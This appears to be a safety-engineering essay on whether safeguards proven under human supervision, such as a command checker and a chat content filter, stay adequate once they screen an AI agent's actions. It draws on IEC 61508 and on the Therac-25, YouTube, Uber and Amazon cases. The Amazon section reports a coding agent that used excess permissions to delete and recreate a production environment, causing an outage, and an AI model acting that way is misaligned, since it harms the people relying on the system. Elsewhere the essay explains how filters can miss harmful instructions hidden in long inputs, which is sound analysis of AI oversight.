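Suppose a single guard misses 5% of intruders. Two guards who work independently and just as hard would together miss only 0.25%. But if each relaxes until they miss 25%, together they will miss 6.25%, which is worse than one guard alone. Two guards do worse than one when each misses more than about 22%, the square root of 5%.

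Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, agreed that guards affect each other's performance, and thought the problem arises whenever someone must decide how many people to assign to a safety-critical task. Apostolakis (2004), in *Redundancy and nuclear security*, replied that redundancy as Sagan discussed it has little relevance to nuclear security. That objection is about nuclear sites and does not affect the arithmetic.

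The command reviewer could become much less careful before reaching the break-even point, because a checker's performance doesn't decline with inattention. An attentive reviewer with no checker would let through ten of the 200 hazardous commands. With a checker that misses 10%, the reviewer could miss half of them and there would still be ten incidents. The company would have paid for the checker without improving safety, although the reviewer's job would have been easier.

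### If the reviewer was hardly reading

If the supervisors were inattentive, the checker's record is more impressive, because the checker must have stopped many more of the hazardous commands itself.

The table shows what the same record would imply for different reviewers. The miss rates in the second and third rows come from the two experiments and are only illustrative. The forecasts use the same assumptions as before.

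| Reviewer misses | Hazardous commands reaching the checker | Checker's miss rate, given one incident | Forecast for the agent's year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 10% | 200 |
| 41% (students with the aid) | 82 | 1.2% | 24 |
| 67% (constant reliability) | 134 | 0.75% | 15 |
| 100% | 200 | 0.5% | 10 |

Most of the fall in the forecast comes early, from 200 to 24 with a reviewer who still catches more than half the hazardous commands but relies on the checker as much as the students relied on their aid. Every row still rests on one incident, which is very thin evidence, but the top of the usual 95% interval falls from 890 incidents in the top row to about 55 in the bottom row.

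In the bottom row, removing the reviewer does not change the incident rate, which is one per million commands with the reviewer and one per million actions without. The forecast is ten incidents only because the agent does ten times as much work. A company in this position could reasonably say that its checker has worked for years without needing the reviewer's help, though nobody had noticed.

I think this argument is right, but it applies only to the reviewer. However little the reviewer read, the engineers who wrote the commands still avoided scripts, knew which customers mattered and stopped when something looked odd. Suppose again that a quarter of the agent's hazardous proposals arrive in scripts and the checker misses 90% of those. Even if it misses only 0.5% of the rest, the company should expect about 460 incidents instead of ten. The estimate was 600 when we assumed that the past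 reviewer was attentive. So if the agent behaves very differently from the engineers, it hardly matters whether the past reviewer paid attention.

The argument also requires a good record. A poor safeguard under nominal supervision fails visibly, as Autopilot did. But someone in the company has to have looked for such failures, because an inattentive reviewer is unlikely to have reported harm that nobody else noticed.

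### Finding out which it was

Job titles and written procedures aren't enough to show whether the supervision was real. Kahn and colleagues compare the US Army's Patriot missile system with the Navy's AEGIS system and conclude that the Army's practices favoured trust in the machine, while the Navy's favoured trust in the human. Alexander and colleagues note that some systems have a person in charge mainly because the law or politics requires one. The company therefore needs evidence of what its own reviewer did.

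The most direct test is to plant commands that look hazardous but can't do any damage, and count how many the reviewer rejects. The test doesn't need many commands. With 20, a reviewer who stops 95% of hazards would reject at least 17 about 98% of the time. A reviewer who reads only half the commands, and stops 95% of the hazards among those, would reject that many less than once in a thousand tests. However, reviewers who hear about the test may start reading more carefully, and the test measures how they work now rather than how they worked during the period the checker's record covers.

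Old logs can help show how carefully the reviewer read commands in the past. A reviewer who regularly approved forty-line commands in two seconds wasn't reading them. Logs from periods when the checker was out of service are even more useful. If the reviewer rejected many more commands on those days, while the engineers did much the same work, the reviewer was probably relying on the checker the rest of the time. If the rejections stayed level, the reviewer either paid attention throughout or never did, and the planted commands can help distinguish the two.

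An attentive reviewer may still have been ineffective. *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires that a safety driver be alert and able to respond in time, and also that the vehicle fail in ways a human supervisor can deal with. For commands, that would mean checking whether the reviewer could have seen the hazards from what was on the screen.

None of these tests shows what the engineers avoided. To find out, the company could let the agent do the maintenance work on an isolated copy of the servers and compare its commands with the engineers' logs. If a type of command is common in the agent's work but missing from the engineers', the checker has no record on it, regardless of who was reviewing. The trial would have to run for longer than a few days, or it could go wrong in the same way as the flight-strip experiment.

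## When do engineering standards accept past use as evidence?

Engineers often want to use a component in a safety system mainly because it has worked well elsewhere. A proven-in-use argument cites that earlier service as evidence that the component is reliable enough for the new job. A company that lets its old checker screen an agent's commands is making the same argument.

IEC 61508 grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4, where 4 is the strictest. As Analog Devices' *The Math Behind Proven in Use* explains, a component normally qualifies because its developers followed the standard's methods. Proven in use, or "Route 2S", is the alternative for a component developed some other way that has a lot of operating experience. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2016), a technical specification, gives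 the detailed conditions for software. It covers the proven-in-use argument only for SIL 1 and SIL 2, however long the component's record is.

Part 8 of ISO 26262 has a similar procedure for cars. In the process industry, IEC 61511 has a related idea called "prior use", which is based on evidence such as good performance in similar operating environments.

These rules are under revision. As of early December 2026, the current edition of IEC 61508 is the second, from 2010. Voting on Part 7 of the third edition closed on November 13, and IEC lists a revised annex on proven in use among the changes. The new Part 3 will replace both the old Part 3 and the 2016 specification. The 61508 Association expects the new edition in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). For cars, the current version of ISO 26262 Part 8 is from 2018 (ISO, *Road vehicles — Functional safety*). ISO opened a 12-week ballot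 on its successor on October 14, 2026, with proven in use still in scope. IEC still sells the 2016 version of IEC 61511 Part 1, with a 2017 amendment (IEC, 2026).

### The same component

The record has to belong to the component that will do the new job. This is hard to ensure for software because developers keep changing it, often because it failed. *Missing Rare Events in Autonomous Vehicle Simulation* argues that developers generally shouldn't count field experience from before the last change that could affect safety. A bug fix can introduce a new bug, so if field experience is the only evidence, the count has to restart at zero after every fix. Developers may be able to keep some of the older experience if they rigorously analyze the change, but they can't just assume that the fix did no harm.

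Suppose the company has run its command checker for five years and changed the rules after each incident, most recently three months ago. Only the last three months of that record are for the current version. If the company had never changed the rules, it would have a longer record, but of a checker with known faults.

According to Analog Devices, some engineers consider any failure caused by a design fault unacceptable, and would fix the cause and start counting again. That is reasonable if they reset the hours of use as well as the failures. *Missing Rare Events* describes developers who keep the old hours but discard the old failures. They can always give some reason why a failure won't recur, so every component eventually has a perfect record.

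### The same use

The IEC requires documentation of every combination of input data, execution order and timing that the argument from past use covers. Those combinations must have occurred with the same relative frequency in the earlier use as in the new use, and the hardware and demand profile must be identical in both.

Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, insist that "identical" has to be taken literally, and give an example. Some critical software has a maintenance mode that lets a technician look at internal data. A particular combination of inputs switches this mode on, and while it is on, the software doesn't do its safety job. The supplier leaves maintenance sessions out of the operating history because they seem irrelevant. A customer then installs the software in a system whose inputs match the history exactly, except that they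 occasionally include that combination. The software will keep failing there, and the customer could not have foreseen this from the supplier's history.

The condition is nearly impossible for complicated software to meet, though, if it is taken literally. Ladkin and Littlewood consider an operating system that has run for 100 million hours without failure. A single "input" to that system is everything it receives between start-up and shutdown, including the order and timing, so the same input is very unlikely to occur twice. They don't see how anyone could demonstrate that future inputs will match past ones. Their method suits simpler protection systems, such as some in nuclear plants, that react to a short stretch of data and then reset to the same starting state.

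The 2016 specification suggests that engineers divide the possible inputs into mathematical classes so that they can look for evidence on each class, which is more practical than looking for exact repetitions.

Conmy and Bate, in *Assuring Safety for Component Based Software Engineering*, split the proven-in-use argument into two claims that need separate support: the component performed well in the old system, and the old system is analogous to the new one. The comparison has to include the hazards the component protects against. Two systems may use the same processor but run at different temperatures, so one matching feature is weak evidence that the others match.

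### Differences that nobody thought of

IEC 61508 requires an impact analysis where the old and new environments differ. Analog Devices notes that the standard gives no guidance on which differences are likely to matter, and suggests looking at factors such as temperature, clock speed and the spread of input values. ISO has drafted a specification for reusing existing car software, ISO/PAS 8926, which also includes an impact analysis, along with an evaluation of whether the software is suitable.

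An impact analysis can cover only the dependencies that somebody thinks to check. Ladkin and Littlewood describe assessors who asked whether some software relied on GPS signals. The developer assured them that it didn't, and had deliberately tried to avoid relying on them. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer anyway, and the software soon stopped working properly.

The standard example of reuse outside the original conditions is flight 501, the first launch of the Ariane 5 rocket, in 1996. *Proven In Use* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) describes how its designers reused Ariane 4's inertial navigation system based on a proven-in-use argument. They left in a function that Ariane 5 didn't need, to avoid requalifying the component. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster than Ariane 4 had, and the unneeded function produced a number too large for the space the software allotted to it. The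 backup navigation unit shut down first, and the main unit, which ran the same software, failed in the same way moments later. The rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds into the flight.

Conmy and Bate point out that the reused subsystems got little extra testing because they were unchanged. Meeting the condition that the component be unchanged made the designers less careful about checking that its use was unchanged too. The good record on Ariane 4 was still good evidence about flights like Ariane 4's.

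### Failures that somebody noticed

A record can only support a claim about failures if it contains the failures. Ladkin and Littlewood require perfect detection, with every failure observed and recorded, including any that other events masked, and no false reports. In the earlier example, all four of the checker's misses would count, including the three that engineers repaired.

Records from real service rarely come close to capturing every failure. Analog Devices lists several reasons: redundancy elsewhere in the system can hide a failure, people don't report failures with minor consequences, and software glitches often vanish before anyone can reproduce them. A human reviewer is also a form of redundancy, so the better the supervision was, the more work the company has to do to account for hidden failures before it can use the record.

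### How much service is enough?

How much past service a component needs depends on the failure rate it must achieve. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* reproduces the standard's limits for low-demand and high-demand systems.

| Level | Low demand: dangerous failures | High or continuous demand: dangerous failures |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 demands | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 hours |
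| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 demands | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million hours |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 demands | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million hours |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 demands | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million hours |

For SIL 2, Analog Devices works from the strict end of the range, one failure in 10 million hours. To be 95% confident of meeting that rate, engineers need 30 million hours of service without a failure, and for 99% confidence they need 46 million. ISO 26262 requires only 70% confidence, which takes 12 million hours at the same failure rate. A component that averages one failure in 10 million hours has about a 30% chance of getting through 12 million hours without a failure, but only a 5% chance of getting through 30 million.

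For a safeguard that acts on demand, 95% confidence that the miss rate is below one in 1,000 requires 3,000 demands without a failure, according to Ladkin and Littlewood's table. Even showing that the miss rate is below one in ten requires about 30. The company's checker had ten demands in a million commands and missed one.

### A backstop that starts getting regular work

A backstop that becomes the main protection may be called on more than once a year, which moves it from low demand to high demand. Even a good rating from its earlier role is then of very little use to the owner.

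Suppose an automatic shutdown misses one demand in 200, which is within the SIL 2 range for low demand. Because of the protections in front of it, it faces a demand only once every ten years, so on average it fails once in 2,000 years. If its owner then removes those protections and it faces 2,000 demands a year, it will fail about ten times a year, or once every 900 hours. In high-demand mode, even SIL 1 requires it to fail less than once in 100,000 hours, which is over 11 years. To meet that requirement, it would have to miss fewer than about one demand in 23,000.

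The command checker was already over the boundary in its supervised role, with ten demands a year. Its one incident a year was about 11 times the SIL 1 limit, and the 200 incidents forecast for the agent's year are about 2,300 times the limit. The company may not need a SIL at all, since losing files is less serious than losing a chemical plant, but a buyer who heard that the checker had "worked for years" would probably not guess that it fell so far short of SIL 1.

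The standard also treats the last layer of protection differently from a layer that has others behind it. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation* quotes a note on how to calculate the hourly failure rate of an "ultimate safety layer". For the last layer, the calculation uses the probability that it has failed at all by a given time, because repairing it afterwards doesn't undo the harm. For any other layer, the calculation uses the share of time it is out of action, because engineers can find and repair a fault while the remaining layers hold.

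For low-demand systems, the standard also defines the average probability of failure as average unavailability. This makes sense for a valve that may have rusted shut since its last test, but it works badly for software, which can be running and still give the wrong answer. Read strictly, the definition gives a content filter that never goes offline a failure probability of zero, even if it misses half the dangerous messages. A company makes a similar mistake when it relies on a filter's uptime as evidence of safety.

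### Collision alerts that earned no credit

Air traffic control has had a stricter rule for backstops, which applied regardless of their track records. These last-resort systems, called "safety nets", include ground computers that warn controllers when two aircraft are getting too close and equipment on board that warns the pilots. FAA's *ACAS* (2022) describes a cascade in which the airborne system acts only if the controller and the ground-based nets have failed.

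According to *Why the Eurocontrol Safety Regulation Commission Policy on Safety Nets* (Brooker, 2004), the policy of Europe's air traffic organisation at the time was that air traffic management had to meet its required level of safety without counting the safety nets.

A good reason for such a rule is that counting a backstop toward a safety target can allow the other safeguards to weaken. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the target is at most one collision in 100 million flying hours, and that the alerts prevent nine out of ten collisions. If planners could count the alerts, they could let the rest of the system get ten times worse and still calculate that the whole system met the target. The alerts would then have to handle ten times as many dangerous situations, probably of different kinds, and might no longer prevent nine out of ten collisions. Under the rule, the system has to be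 safe enough with the alerts switched off, so the alerts provide extra safety.

Brooker thought the policy was wrong because it didn't follow from the way air traffic management sets safety targets and analyses hazards, and because it would tend to slow safety improvements. The second objection is serious, since an authority that gets no credit for better alerts has less reason to pay for them. Eurocontrol's *Explanatory Material on Ground Based Safety Nets* later acknowledged, after questions from the industry, that the policy needed modifying, so it would be a mistake to cite the 2004 version as today's rule.

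The policy can still help the company think about its checker. With the reviewer alone, the servers would have had ten incidents a year. If the company could accept ten, the checker was extra protection and nobody had to know its miss rate. Once the reviewer is gone, the checker has to meet the whole target by itself.

### A chat filter under the same conditions

Suppose the company has a content filter that has screened a public chatbot for five years, and it wants the filter to screen everything an AI agent reads and does. How many of the conditions could the company meet?

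It could meet the condition of an unchanged component if it freezes the filter's model, threshold and any written instructions. It would need the supplier's cooperation to do this if the supplier hosts and updates the filter. It would also have to examine whatever sits between the agent and the filter. A chat filter takes sentences as input, so somebody may have to write a program that turns each tool call into text, and that program would have no track record.

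A filter that judges each message separately, with randomness switched off, is also fairly close to the simple systems that Ladkin and Littlewood's method suits. If the company instead gives the filter the agent's whole trajectory, each trajectory is one very long input, and hardly any two will be alike.

The filter does not meet the condition of identical use. Its record comes from what people typed and what a chatbot answered, but an agent also reads web pages, configuration files and thousands of lines of program output, and it produces commands. The filter might examine only the first few thousand words of its input, a limit that would never have mattered in a chat. It would then miss every dangerous instruction near the end of a long file, much as otherwise reliable software failed in the maintenance mode.

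The hazards also differ, so Conmy and Bate's comparison would fail even if the inputs looked similar. A chat filter screens for text that could hurt someone who reads it or acts on it. A command to delete a customer's records contains nothing offensive and does its damage without anyone reading it.

Whether the filter has had enough demands depends on where it was used. The public chatbot from the first section would supply 3,000 demands in 150,000 messages, while the homework site would need 750 million messages to supply as many. But the target is 3,000 demands with no failures, so the company also has to know that the filter didn't fail on any of them.

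The mathematics depends on every failure being detected, which is hard to establish for a chat filter. A person who asked for something dangerous and got it is unlikely to complain, and nobody else may have seen the conversation. An independent check on a sample of the allowed messages would give the company a decent estimate of the miss rate, but it would not detect every miss.

The company should carry out an impact analysis, because that is where it would discover most of these problems. Done honestly, the analysis would show that the filter does not formally qualify as proven in use for an agent, even at SIL 1, because the inputs, their frequencies and the hazards have all changed.

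### What the strict conditions throw away

One could object that these conditions are too strict, because five years of service is some evidence and a rule that gives it no credit ignores that evidence.

The reply is right that a record can still be informative when it fails the conditions, although it can't replace the evidence that the standard would otherwise require. Ladkin and Littlewood cite several attempts to learn more from an imperfect history, including work by the reliability researcher Peter Bishop on adjusting worst-case reliability bounds to a new operational profile. Other attempts combine the history with separate evidence that the software is free of faults.

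A simple version of the adjustment uses the classes of input that the 2016 specification recommends. Suppose the filter's five-year record includes 1,000 confirmed dangerous inputs, and the company estimates how often an agent will encounter each class.

| Kind of dangerous input | Number in the chat record | Missed | Expected share of the agent's demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request for something harmful | 900 | 9 (1%) | 20% |
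| Harmful instruction hidden in pasted text | 100 | 20 (20%) | 50% |
| Harmful tool call | 0 | unknown | 30% |

In the chat record, the filter missed 2.9% of dangerous inputs. For the agent, misses in the first two rows make up 0.2% and 10% of all demands, and misses in the last row could make up anywhere from 0% to 30%. If the filter's performance on the first two kinds carries over, its miss rate in the new role is between about 10% and 40%.

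That is a wide range, but the company has learned that the old figure is at least three times too low and that testing the filter on tool calls would be the most useful next step. It couldn't have learned either from a verdict of "not proven in use". However, the calculation depends on the table having the right rows, and an agent may meet a kind of danger that nobody listed.

The company could also narrow the new role so that more of the record applies. *Proven In Use* says that the argument must address the risk of operating outside the old profile, for example by detecting when conditions have shifted or by limiting the environment. An agent that only answers customers' questions, with no access to commands or files, is much closer to the old chatbot than an agent that maintains servers. The company could start with the question-answering agent and add tools as it gathers evidence about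 each one.

### Standards written for AI

The new edition of IEC 61508 will not settle when past use counts as evidence for AI components. IEC says that Part 1 will clarify how its scope relates to AI, but that its AI-related requirements will be limited to hazard and risk analysis and that it will refer readers to outside guidance. BSI's draft text for Part 3 names that guidance as ISO/IEC TR 5469 and the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series.

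TR 5469 sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for Class I. Class II needs additional methods, which engineers can identify. For Class III, nobody has yet identified a sufficient set of methods. A filter built on a large language model would be hard to place in Class I, because engineers can't trace its decisions to rules they can review.

Other standards rely on a structured argument about the whole system. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. Under it, developers provide an assurance argument, meet requirements for training and test data, and monitor the system after release. Koopman was the principal author of UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products. It requires a safety case, which is an argument backed by evidence that the product is acceptably safe for a defined use. The owner is expected to keep revising the case as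 field data come in.

In a safety case, the company could present the chat filter's five-year record as one piece of evidence, alongside tests on tool calls and limits on what the agent may do. It would get some credit for those years without claiming that nothing had changed. But it would no longer have a fixed target such as 3,000 demands, and an assessor would have to judge whether the evidence as a whole is good enough.

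## Where have reused safeguards failed after their role changed?

Assessors can learn from four cases in which other organisations changed a safeguard's role, although the evidence is uneven. Investigators studied a radiotherapy machine and a self-driving test car in detail. The evidence on a video site is mostly the company's own figures, and the evidence on a cloud company's coding agent is a newspaper report that the company disputes.

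### Therac-25: interlocks that hid a software fault

The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine that could treat patients with either electrons or X-rays. In electron mode, magnets spread the beam to a safe concentration before it reached the patient. X-ray mode used a beam current about 100 times greater and aimed the electron beam at a target that turned it into X-rays. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each mode. The main danger was that the stronger beam would come on while the turntable was in the wrong position, with nothing in the way to weaken or spread it.

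AECL, the Canadian company that made the Therac-25, had earlier built the Therac-6 and the Therac-20 with a French partner. Both were based on machines that hospitals had already used without a computer. Adding one made them more convenient, but they kept the hardware interlocks, which physically prevent the beam from turning on when something is out of place. For the Therac-25, AECL reused software from both machines and replaced many of the interlocks with software checks.

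Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, pieced together the consequences from lawsuits and government documents. AECL's March 1983 safety analysis left out remaining software errors on the grounds that simulator tests and field use had reduced them. It also put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, without justification. AECL effectively made a proven-in-use argument, in a couple of sentences, for software that was about to take on a much bigger role.

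Hospitals used the new machine for about two years, apparently without incident. Then, between June 1985 and January 1987, six patients received massive overdoses, although only 11 of the machines were in use. A typical single dose was around 200 rads, but the physicist at the first hospital later estimated that the patient there had received one or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 rads.

Two of the overdoses occurred at a clinic in Tyler, Texas, in March and April 1986, and both patients died. In each case the operator mistakenly typed "x" for X-ray, then moved the cursor back up and changed it to "e" for electron. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and a programming error made it ignore most of the operator's changes during that time. If the operator finished the correction within those eight seconds, the screen showed electron mode and the turntable moved to the electron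 position, but other settings stayed set for X-rays.

The clinic had treated more than 500 patients over two years before the first of these accidents. During that time the operator had become faster at typing, and only a fast typist could trigger the fault. AECL's engineer could not reproduce it until the hospital's physicist explained that the editing had to be quick. So the conditions under which the clinic had earned its record were slowly changing as the record grew longer.

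The same fault had gone unrecognised on the older Therac-20. At the University of Chicago, a Therac-20 blew fuses and tripped breakers whenever a new class of students started using it, sometimes three times a week, and then the problem disappeared for months. After hearing about the Therac-25's software problem, the physicist there, Frank Borger, experimented with the machine and traced the blown fuses to the same bug. The students made many different mistakes, and some of their unusual corrections triggered it.

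On the Therac-20, the software fault was only a nuisance because independent protective circuits kept the beam from turning on. The Chicago machine had been blowing fuses ever since the hospital acquired it, but no one had been injured, so a count of injuries would not have revealed the fault. The fault was already occurring on the Therac-20 before AECL left out the protective circuits on the Therac-25, whereas a new flight path triggered the fault in Ariane 5's reused software.

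AECL would have had difficulty noticing this from its own files. Its quality assurance manager apparently learned only after the accidents that the Therac-25 contained routines from the Therac-20.

The shared fault explains only the two Tyler overdoses. A different fault caused the last accident, in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987. The software skipped its check of the turntable's position whenever a counter was at zero. The counter went up by one on each pass through a routine but could not go above 255, so every 256th pass returned it to zero. An operator who pressed the "set" button at that moment could start treatment with the turntable in the wrong place. If the timing was random, that would happen about once in 256 presses, and someone who tested the button 100 times would have about a two in three chance of never seeing the fault.

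Nobody can determine which software errors, if any, caused the other three overdoses. Leveson and Turner also describe failings that had little to do with reuse. One person had written the software, with very little documentation, and AECL kept telling hospitals that an overdose was impossible. After an accident in Hamilton, Ontario, the company blamed a switch, changed it, and claimed that safety had improved by at least five orders of magnitude. A few months later, the machine in Yakima injured a patient, and staff there afterward cited that figure to explain why they hadn't suspected the machine.

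The operators could not have made up for the missing interlocks. They sat outside the shielded treatment room, and on some days one clinic had 40 minor malfunctions. In the first Tyler accident, the display showed that the patient had received far too low a dose, because the strong beam had overwhelmed the sensors. The operator therefore told the machine to continue, as was normal.

AECL eventually fitted a hardware circuit that shuts off the beam after a single abnormal pulse, and a device that independently measures the turntable's position. An FDA official wrote afterwards that the agency couldn't be certain all the dangerous software errors had been found, but was confident the new safety features would prevent catastrophic results. AECL's later safety analysis still assigned the same failure rate to every kind of software error, and justified it by the software's "historical performance".

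The Therac-25 is strong evidence that a component can owe its clean record entirely to the backups behind it. Leveson and Turner conclude that safety is a property of the system in which software is used, not of the software itself. Adding a backup isn't always enough. In *The Therac-25*, a retrospective written 30 years later, Leveson observes that software often controls the hardware backups that remain. When it does, a backup may share a fault with the system it is meant to protect against.

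### YouTube: classifiers without their reviewers

The Therac-25's software was dangerous because it failed to stop radiation overdoses. A safeguard that loses human review can also block too much, as YouTube's did in 2020.

YouTube normally enforced its rules with both human reviewers and automated classifiers. The Independent's *YouTube removes record number of videos as human moderators replaced by AI* explains that people reviewed potentially harmful videos, and that YouTube also used their decisions to train the classifiers. When the pandemic kept many reviewers at home, YouTube could either limit removals to what the remaining reviewers could handle or let its systems remove more videos without waiting for a person. It chose the second option, to "cast a wider net", according to MyJoyOnline.

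YouTube removed more videos from April to June, the first full quarter under the new arrangement, than in any previous quarter, according to its *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020). The Jakarta Post (2020) puts the total at slightly more than 11.4 million, nearly double the previous quarter's. YouTube's counts of appeals and reinstatements also rose.

| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
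|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | about 6 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated | 41,000 | 160,000 |
| Reinstatements as a share of appeals | 25% | 49% |
| Reinstatements as a share of removals | 0.7% | 1.4% |

Some of the videos reinstated in the second quarter may have been appealed in the first, so the shares are approximate. But both shares doubled, which suggests that the classifiers made more mistakes per removal than classifiers and reviewers had made together.

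The number of mistaken removals is much harder to estimate. YouTube admitted to an error in 1.4% of removals, but the true share is probably higher because many people never appeal. If the unappealed removals were wrong as often as the appealed ones, about 5.6 million would have been mistakes. That figure is surely too high, because people who know they broke the rules have little reason to appeal. Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020) reports that 42% of the removed videos had no views, so many uploaders may not have noticed or cared.

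A site can wrongly remove many more videos when people stop checking a classifier's work, even if the classifier is as accurate as before. In an invented example, a classifier flags a million videos, of which 800,000 break the rules and 200,000 don't. Reviewers check them all, correctly clear 190,000 and approve the rest for removal. The site then removes 810,000 videos, 10,000 of them (1.2%) by mistake. If the site stops using reviewers and removes everything the classifier flags, total removals rise by less than a quarter, but mistaken removals rise from 10,000 to 200,000.

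YouTube's removals rose by far more than 25%. Much of the increase seems to have come from the classifiers flagging more content. A less likely explanation is that reviewers used to clear nearly half of what the classifiers flagged. Removals more than tripled in areas such as child safety and violent extremism, where YouTube wanted to be especially cautious.

The YouTube case is weaker evidence than it first appears, because YouTube took away reviewers and changed how readily it removed videos at the same time. Nobody outside the company can separate the two effects. People may also have uploaded different videos during lockdown. And YouTube expected the extra mistakes and hired more staff to handle appeals, so the failures were not a surprise, as they were with the Therac-25. The company knew the classifiers were not accurate enough to work alone and chose to remove too much rather than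 too little.

The figures also cover only harmless videos removed by mistake, because no one appeals when the classifiers leave a harmful video up. Removing more videos probably lowered the miss rate, but the figures can't confirm it.

YouTube later brought human moderators back. YouGov cites a Financial Times report in which the automated systems were described as "over-zealous". Neal Mohan, then the company's chief product officer, said that computers lack people's ability to understand the cultural context and nuance of a claim. A long absence of reviewers might also have harmed the classifiers, which learned from the reviewers' decisions and would have had fewer recent ones to learn from.

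### Uber: a brake that could not share the car

YouTube could keep its classifiers running after their role changed, but the company testing self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, had to switch its safeguard off.

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo XC90, with its own automated driving system. The most detailed account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

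Volvo sold Uber's car with forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which were backstops for a human driver. They worked normally when a person drove the car but switched off automatically when Uber's computer took control.

Volvo and Uber considered their systems incompatible for two reasons. Volvo's radars and Uber's operated on the same frequencies, so each system was likely to misinterpret the other's signals. Both systems could also send commands to the brakes, and the part of the car that received those commands had no way to prioritize them. This hadn't mattered in a normal Volvo, where only one computer sent emergency braking commands.

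Uber did not fully replace what it had switched off. When its own system detected an emergency, it waited one second to confirm that the hazard was real or let the operator take over. Uber was worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The system then braked as hard as its limits allowed if that could still prevent a collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, without braking hard to make the collision less severe.

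The person in the driver's seat was the remaining protection. Fortune (2019) reports that she was watching a video on a mobile device, and that Uber had cut the number of safety drivers per car from two to one less than five months earlier. She looked down towards the centre console 23 times during the last three minutes.

Volvo later simulated what its own systems would have done. In the table, their simulated actions appear alongside what actually happened.

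| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 | The operator looks down |
| 5.6 | Uber's system first detects Herzberg |
| 2.5 | Volvo's warning would have sounded |
| 1.4 | Volvo's automatic braking would have started |
| 1.2 | Uber's system recognises an emergency and begins its one-second wait |
| About 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | Uber's system sounds an alert |
| 0.02 | The operator begins to steer |

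Volvo simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg was walking. Without any response from the operator, the automatic brakes kept the car from hitting her in 17 of them and slowed it to less than 10 mph before impact in the other three. The real car hit her at 39 mph. The warning might also have given the operator time to react, since it would have sounded about a second and a half before she looked up.

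The simulation may be too favourable. Volvo ran it on its own product and assumed the sensors worked perfectly. The pedestrian feature was rated for speeds of up to 43 mph, and the car was travelling at 43 to 45 mph for most of the approach. Still, the NTSB found that switching off the Volvo systems without replacing their full capabilities removed a layer of protection and made the tests riskier.

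After the crash, Uber made Volvo's warning and emergency braking available while its own system was driving. It also changed its software to brake as hard as its limits allowed even when a collision was unavoidable, and to keep an object's movement history after reclassifying it. The old software had repeatedly reclassified Herzberg as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, each time erasing the history it needed to predict her path. Uber told investigators that the new software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

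A backstop's record with human drivers doesn't show whether it can operate at all alongside a new controller. Uber could not simply carry the brake over, and a company that counted it among the car's safety features would have been wrong whenever the computer was driving. The brake's earlier record didn't mislead anyone in this case, because the brake was never used in its new role.

The crash had causes besides the brake. The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's weak safety culture among the contributing factors. It also found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

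Uber's driving system also had a track record under human supervision. The fleet had travelled the route of the crash about 50,000 times. In the 18 months before the crash, Uber recorded 37 crashes and incidents with the computer driving, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car. This record might have looked reassuring even though Uber had not designed the system to allow for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. Presumably, on earlier trips either nobody crossed in front of the car at a bad moment or the operator intervened.

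### Kiro: an agent with an engineer's permissions

Access rights and approval rules are safeguards too. Access rights limit what an engineer can change, and approval rules require somebody else to agree before a risky change goes ahead. Their track records have the same problem as a brake's, as an incident at Amazon may illustrate.

In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that one of the systems at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, had been interrupted for 13 hours in mid-December 2025. Engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, to make changes. According to The Standard's *Amazons cloud unit hit was hit by least two outages involving AI*, which repeated the report's main claims, the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

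In the newspaper's report, *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, employees said that the company's existing rules treated AI tools, including Kiro, as an extension of the person using them and gave them the same permissions. A second person normally had to approve such changes, but the engineers involved didn't need this approval. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* quotes one of the newspaper's unnamed sources, who said that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention" and that the outages were "entirely foreseeable".

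Amazon published a reply the next day. It blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It also said the interruption affected only AWS Cost Explorer, a service for tracking spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customers had contacted the company about it. Amazon had also told the Financial Times that Kiro by default asks for permission before acting, but that this engineer had broader access than expected. The Decoder reports that Amazon called the involvement of AI tools "a coincidence" and said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with them.

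In both accounts, an engineer had more access than was appropriate, and an agent used that access to make a damaging change. The accounts differ on whether the agent mattered. Amazon is right that an engineer with the same access could have deleted the same environment, but no public evidence settles whether an engineer would have done so.

Human judgment can also hide excess permissions. An engineer with permission to delete an entire production system will usually look for a smaller repair first, so the company's record contains no wrongful deletions and its access controls look adequate. An agent that considers deletion a reasonable fix would test those controls in a way people seldom did.

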